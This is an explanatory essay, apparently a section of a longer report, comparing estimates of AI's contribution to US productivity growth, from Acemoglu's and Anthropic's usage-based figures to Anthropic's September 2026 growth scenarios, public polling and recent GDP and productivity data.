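Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year and the 1.1 points here are both estimates of TFP growth from Hulten's rule. The difference comes from the inputs and from the logarithm:

| Input | Acemoglu | Tamkin and McCrory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy where AI saves labour | 4.6% | about 11% (implied) |
| Labour saved on those tasks | 27% | about 80% |
| How the formula counts that saving | 0.27 | 1.61 |
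| Labour share | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | about 11% |

The second result is about 15 times the first. The larger share of the economy accounts for a factor of 2.4, the larger saving for a factor of 3, and the logarithm for a factor of 2. So most of the disagreement is about how much time AI saves on a task and how to count that saving, rather than how many tasks AI can help with.

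Acemoglu's 27% comes from experiments. Tamkin and McCrory list trials that found time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and at least one in which AI made people slower. They suggest that trials find savings smaller than 80% because they include the time spent fixing AI's work, or because they tested older models. If the time spent fixing AI's work is the main reason, 80% is too high for estimating productivity growth. With a 27% saving, their formula gives about 0.35 points a year instead of 1.8.

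Anthropic's usage data have an advantage over the computer-vision figure that Acemoglu borrowed as evidence of the share of the economy affected by AI. People already use Claude for the tasks in Anthropic's sample, which is stronger evidence that it is worth using for at least some of those tasks.

### Failed tasks and bottlenecks

In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million Claude.ai conversations and a million business requests. Claude judged that 67% of the tasks on Claude.ai had succeeded, compared with 49% of the business requests, which are single exchanges with no chance for the user to correct a mistake. Multiplying each task's gain by its success rate lowered the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for business use. Even an extra 1.0 point a year for a decade would return US productivity growth to its pace in the late 1990s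 and early 2000s.

This adjustment may be too small because it leaves out the time lost to failed attempts. A job might take 100 minutes by hand and 20 with AI, with AI failing one time in three. If the worker then has to redo the job by hand, the average time is 20 minutes plus a third of 100, or about 53. That is less than a twofold speed-up, and it would reduce the 1.8 points to about 0.7. Anthropic assumed a milder case, in which workers know which parts of a task AI can handle and use it only for those. Experienced users may come close to that.

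Bottleneck tasks lower the estimate further. Suppose a consultant spends four hours writing a report for each client and four hours meeting the client. Each client needs both. If AI makes the writing five times as fast, the eight hours of work becomes 4.8, and the consultant produces 67% more per hour. Meetings now take 83% of the time. Even if the reports took no time, the consultant could only double the original number of clients.

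The result is different if the consultant can make up for fewer meetings with more or better reports. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Below 1, tasks depend on each other and the slow ones hold back the job. Above 1, workers can concentrate on whatever AI speeds up most. The original estimate assumes exactly 1. Anthropic did not measure σ but tried several values, and its formula gives these results for the consultant and for the United States:

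| σ | Consultant's output per hour | Added to US labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 times | 0.7–0.9 points a year |
| 1 | 2.24 times | 1.8 points a year |
| 1.5 | 2.49 times | 2.2–2.6 points a year |

With the elasticity σ at 0.5, also accounting for failed tasks lowers the estimate to 0.8 points for Claude.ai and 0.6 for business use. A σ below 1 seems more realistic for most jobs, since a teacher who plans lessons in half the time still has to teach them. Anthropic applied the lower elasticity only to tasks within the same job and kept its original assumption between occupations, so even the 0.6 estimate doesn't account for the cost disease Gale worries about.

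### What better models would change

The main argument that these figures are too low is that they don't account for improvements in AI. Tamkin and McCrory think their estimate could become "an approximate lower bound" as models progress, and the January revision used data from before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. METR, which measures the length of programming tasks that AI can complete half the time, put the previous model, Sonnet 4.5, at 2 hours and Opus 4.5 at about 5.

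How much this adds depends on what improves. If AI stopped failing and nothing else changed, the revised estimate would return only to 1.8. Doubling the speed-up from fivefold to tenfold would raise 1.8 to about 2.6 with σ at 1. But with σ at 0.5, it would raise the lower estimates by only about an eighth, because the remaining tasks already take up most of the time.

The number of tasks AI reaches affects the estimate much more. For the larger sample, Anthropic had to decide how often a task must appear before it counts. It chose 200 conversations per million because that reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year, so the match is not independent confirmation. With a cut-off of 15 per million, the estimate rises to about 5 points a year, which would bring GDP growth to around 7%. That is too high for the models of 2025, since it assumes that everyone would soon use AI for tasks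 that hardly anyone used it for. But it shows how much growth the same method would predict if AI were regularly used for that wider range of tasks.

People would still have to read and check what AI produces, which the first estimate left out. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Staff wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Checking had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, the company where AI use was probably most advanced.

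OpenAI's GDPval is a more direct test of progress on professional work. It gives models realistic assignments from a range of occupations and compares the finished work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed scores from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for the older GPT-5.5. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and on the usual scale the gap between the two OpenAI models means that the newer one's work would win about four comparisons in five. That is rapid progress, but the ratings can't be converted into a growth rate because they don't measure the hours saved, the cost of checking, the number of companies using the model or the rest of the job. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP, since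 AI's effects are so uneven. That choice is sensible for estimating growth, because Hulten's rule weights tasks in much the same way. A high rating also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six newer models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its staff.

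## September 2026: Anthropic's three growth scenarios, and growth so far

Anthropic's estimates from usage data assume AI stays at its 2025 level for ten years. In September 2026 the company published a model that allows AI to improve. One of its five authors, Peter McCrory, had also worked on the 1.8-point estimate. Another, Anton Korinek, discussed Altman's essay with him at the 2022 seminar and now leads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use the model to calculate US GDP, wages and unemployment in 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme assumptions about AI. They say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

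### How the model works

In the model, output comes from many tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Either labour or capital (including AI) does each task, whichever is cheaper. Tasks substitute poorly for one another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.5), so bottleneck tasks limit the gains.

AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of US workers. As AI takes over some of their tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers and more workers in other occupations, such as electricians. People who lose cognitive jobs must look for work, mostly in those other occupations, and unemployment rises while they search.

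Five inputs describe AI in each scenario:

- Reach is the share of all tasks, weighted by wages, that AI affects.
- Adoption is the share of that work for which people actually use AI.
- The gain is how much more productive AI makes the work it touches.
- The automation share is how much of the work done with AI it does in a person's place.
- The last input is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates.

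Two more numbers describe friction in the labour market. One is how effective people's job searches are outside their own group of occupations compared with inside it. The other is how quickly employers advertise the jobs they need to fill in growing occupations.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
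| Productivity gain | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | same as 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | same as 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of search in the other group | same as 2030 | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of missing jobs advertised each month | same as 2030 | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Multiplying reach by adoption gives the share of all US work done with AI. That share is 1.4% in mid-2026 and 4%, 12% or 30% in 2030, depending on the scenario.

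The starting value for reach comes from data on how people use Claude at work. The starting value for adoption is a judgement based on a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, often for only a few tasks. The 2030 values are assumptions. The gains are more cautious than in Anthropic's earlier work. Even in the extreme scenario, AI makes a task only 2.2 times as fast, whereas Tamkin and McCrory used a fivefold speed-up.

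For small changes, the effect on TFP follows Hulten's rule:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × reach × adoption × ln(1 + productivity gain)

In the substantial scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by much more, 8.3%, because investors build the computers and data centres that automated work needs, which makes the capital stock 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI.

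| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
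| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's view. Its TFP gain of 0.7% equals the total he predicts over ten years, though it arrives by 2030. In the substantial scenario, the economy would be growing faster than the 4.7% it grew in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

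In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and capital owners receive all the extra income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' lost income. The split between lower pay and lost jobs depends heavily on how fast wages adjust. If wages adjusted immediately, cognitive pay would be 42% lower than without AI and unemployment would stay near normal. The speed of adjustment affects GDP much less. With immediate adjustment, GDP would be 36.6% above the no-AI path.

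### What "15% a year" means

The 15.4% is the growth rate in the last year of the scenario. The chart in *How AI might reshape the economy*, which accompanies Brown (2026), shows GDP rising from roughly $31 trillion in January 2026 to $44.44 trillion in January 2030. That averages about 9.4% a year, just below Amodei's range of 10–20%.

These amounts are in 2025 prices. Jack Clark's figure of $44 trillion almost certainly comes from the extreme scenario. If so, it excludes inflation and rests on assumptions to which the economists who chose them gave no probability. Clark seems to expect something slower. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, an NPR report, he says that AI "will get really, really good" but will spread through the economy more slowly than people think. In this model, with the extreme scenario's reach and gain but the modest scenario's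 lower adoption, AI would do 10% of all work instead of 30%, and by the formula above the TFP gain would be a third as large.

In the explorer, an interactive web page based on the paper, Anthropic writes that growth of 15% a year would double the economy every 4.5 years, but at 15% compounded annually it would take almost five. The figures differ because the paper measures growth as a log change, the natural logarithm of the ratio of this year's GDP to last year's. The 15% is a log change of 0.154, which is an ordinary increase of about 16.6%. Dividing ln 2, or 0.693, by 0.154 gives 4.5 years.

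Even if the economy reached that rate, it might not grow that fast for long enough to double. In this scenario AI does 30% of all work by 2030, and cognitive work is only 62.4% of the total, so AI's share could roughly double before it was doing all cognitive work. After that, growth would depend on AI getting better at the same tasks or on robots taking over physical ones. Amodei wrote of *sustained* growth of 10–20%, which is a stronger claim than any of the model's results.

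### What the extreme scenario needs

The share of US work done with AI would have to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years. AI would have to do nearly all of that work alone, and no new cognitive tasks would appear for people. Anthropic thinks this would probably require self-improving AI and unusually fast adoption.

It would also take an enormous amount of investment. The capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Capital in the model is normally worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, so the extra capital comes to about $66 trillion, on top of ordinary investment. That is around half of US output between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Foreign investors could pay for part of it. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow more easily than past saving rates would suggest. They justify this on the grounds that the world market finances computing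 capacity and that it can be built in a year or two.

They also tested a less optimistic assumption, in which the same rise in returns attracts a third as much extra capital in percentage terms. GDP is then 21.3% above the no-AI path instead of 32.4%, which lowers average growth from 9.4% to about 7% a year. The average wage is 9.2% below its no-AI path instead of 9.7% above it, because capital is scarcer and its owners receive more of the gain. Investment is therefore one of the main uncertainties in the extreme scenario, even if AI improves as fast as the scenario assumes.

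Faster research, on which Amodei's argument mostly depends, adds very little to growth in the model. The model sets in advance the share of GDP spent on research each year, so AI increases research only by making the economy larger. A 32% larger economy does about 32% more research, which raises the yearly growth of the stock of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02%. By 2030 the stock is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Even if research stayed that much higher for decades, the stock would end up just 10% larger, because new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate.

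This is not much evidence against Amodei, because he expects AI to make research many times more productive and the model doesn't include that. It also leaves out the possibility that new ideas lead to better AI, so any gains from self-improving AI have to be built into the assumed reach, adoption and gain. Korinek and colleagues say their research effect is probably a lower bound. In their model, growth could briefly exceed 10% with almost no help from faster research, provided AI spread quickly enough and investors built enough capital.

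### Omissions and objections

The model ends in 2030, largely because it doesn't include robots. If machines became good at physical work before then, GDP could be higher than in any of the three scenarios, and electricians and construction workers would lose the protection from automation that raises their wages in the model.

Other omissions could make the growth figures too high. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) objects that the model accounts for what the economy can produce but not whether people can afford to buy it. Unemployed people spend less, which can put other people out of work. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost the same as without AI, so the extra output would have to go to the owners of capital or into building more capital. That could work during an investment boom, but a fall in investment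 would then be very damaging. The model also leaves out recessions and financial crises.

Politics could also slow adoption. Brown mentions opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development. Anthropic's own policy proposals could have the same effect. Its June 2026 policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes more generous unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches about 10%. If disruption on that scale happened faster than the economy could adapt, Anthropic would also support regulating how quickly firms displace workers. The extreme scenario includes no such response, although unemployment in it reaches 11.9%.

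Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the results. Some thought the extreme scenario was better called a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that employment in exposed occupations would fall at all, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

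Korinek and colleagues changed the model in response to two of the comments, so that returns to capital can now rise and cognitive wages can diverge from other wages. They agree that many of the remaining criticisms identify real limitations, and plan to address many of them in later versions.

### What the public expects

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities, how much people would use it, how much time it saves, how often it would work alone and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into inputs for the model.

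The median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks as well as a skilled professional by 2030. The tasks ranged from business emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent also expected people to use AI for 40% of what it could do, AI to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, and displaced workers to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

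In the model, the median outcome from these answers is close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and growth of 5.3% by 2030. The middle half of the answers imply growth between 3% and 10%, so about a quarter imply 10% or more. Respondents did not predict growth themselves, and the results include only the 3,259 who answered all five questions for 2030.

The conversion from tasks to the whole economy is also doubtful. The answers about the eight tasks imply that, for the median cognitive worker, AI will be able to do 71% of cognitive work by 2030. Asked about their own working hours, respondents gave a median answer of 27%. By that figure, AI could do about 17% of all tasks, less than in even the modest scenario. People may underestimate how much of their own job AI could do, but they know that job far better than bookkeeping or scientific research.

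### Growth so far

Official figures do not yet show growth close to 10%. In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put real growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from its first estimate of 3.4%. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept growing at the quarter's pace.

U.S. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.2% in the fourth, according to the chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimates growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second. Growth over the four quarters was about 2.2%, which is normal for the United States. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports an estimate of 2.9%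 for the current quarter.

Some of the third quarter's growth came from building AI rather than using it. A data centre adds to GDP as soon as construction starts, even if no one does useful work with it later. Brown attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to spending on AI infrastructure and software, but gives no figure for AI's share. Total spending on data centres would overstate that share, because GDP excludes the value of imported chips and servers.

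Labour productivity is a better measure of whether AI helps people produce more, although new equipment raises it too. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and by 2.1% over the whole year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Both figures came out before the upward revision to GDP, which will probably add a few tenths of a percentage point to the yearly one.

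Productivity growth over the past year was slightly above its 1.8% average since 2019. Anthropic's January estimate that AI would add 1.0 to 1.2 points a year was an average over ten years, and the effect should be smaller at the start. If AI were already adding that much, growth would be close to 3%. The new model's mid-2026 inputs imply that AI has raised productivity by about 0.3% in total since 2024, before counting any extra capital. That would be roughly 0.15 points a year, about half of the recent improvement. Productivity growth often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons.

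The same problem makes it hard to tell which scenario the economy is in. In January 2026, the highest of the four lines in Brown's chart of the scenarios was only about 0.6% above the lowest, and almost all the divergence comes after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains were increasing. A move towards the extreme scenario should show up in those measures before it shows up in GDP, since a data-centre boom can raise GDP before AI has made anyone more productive.
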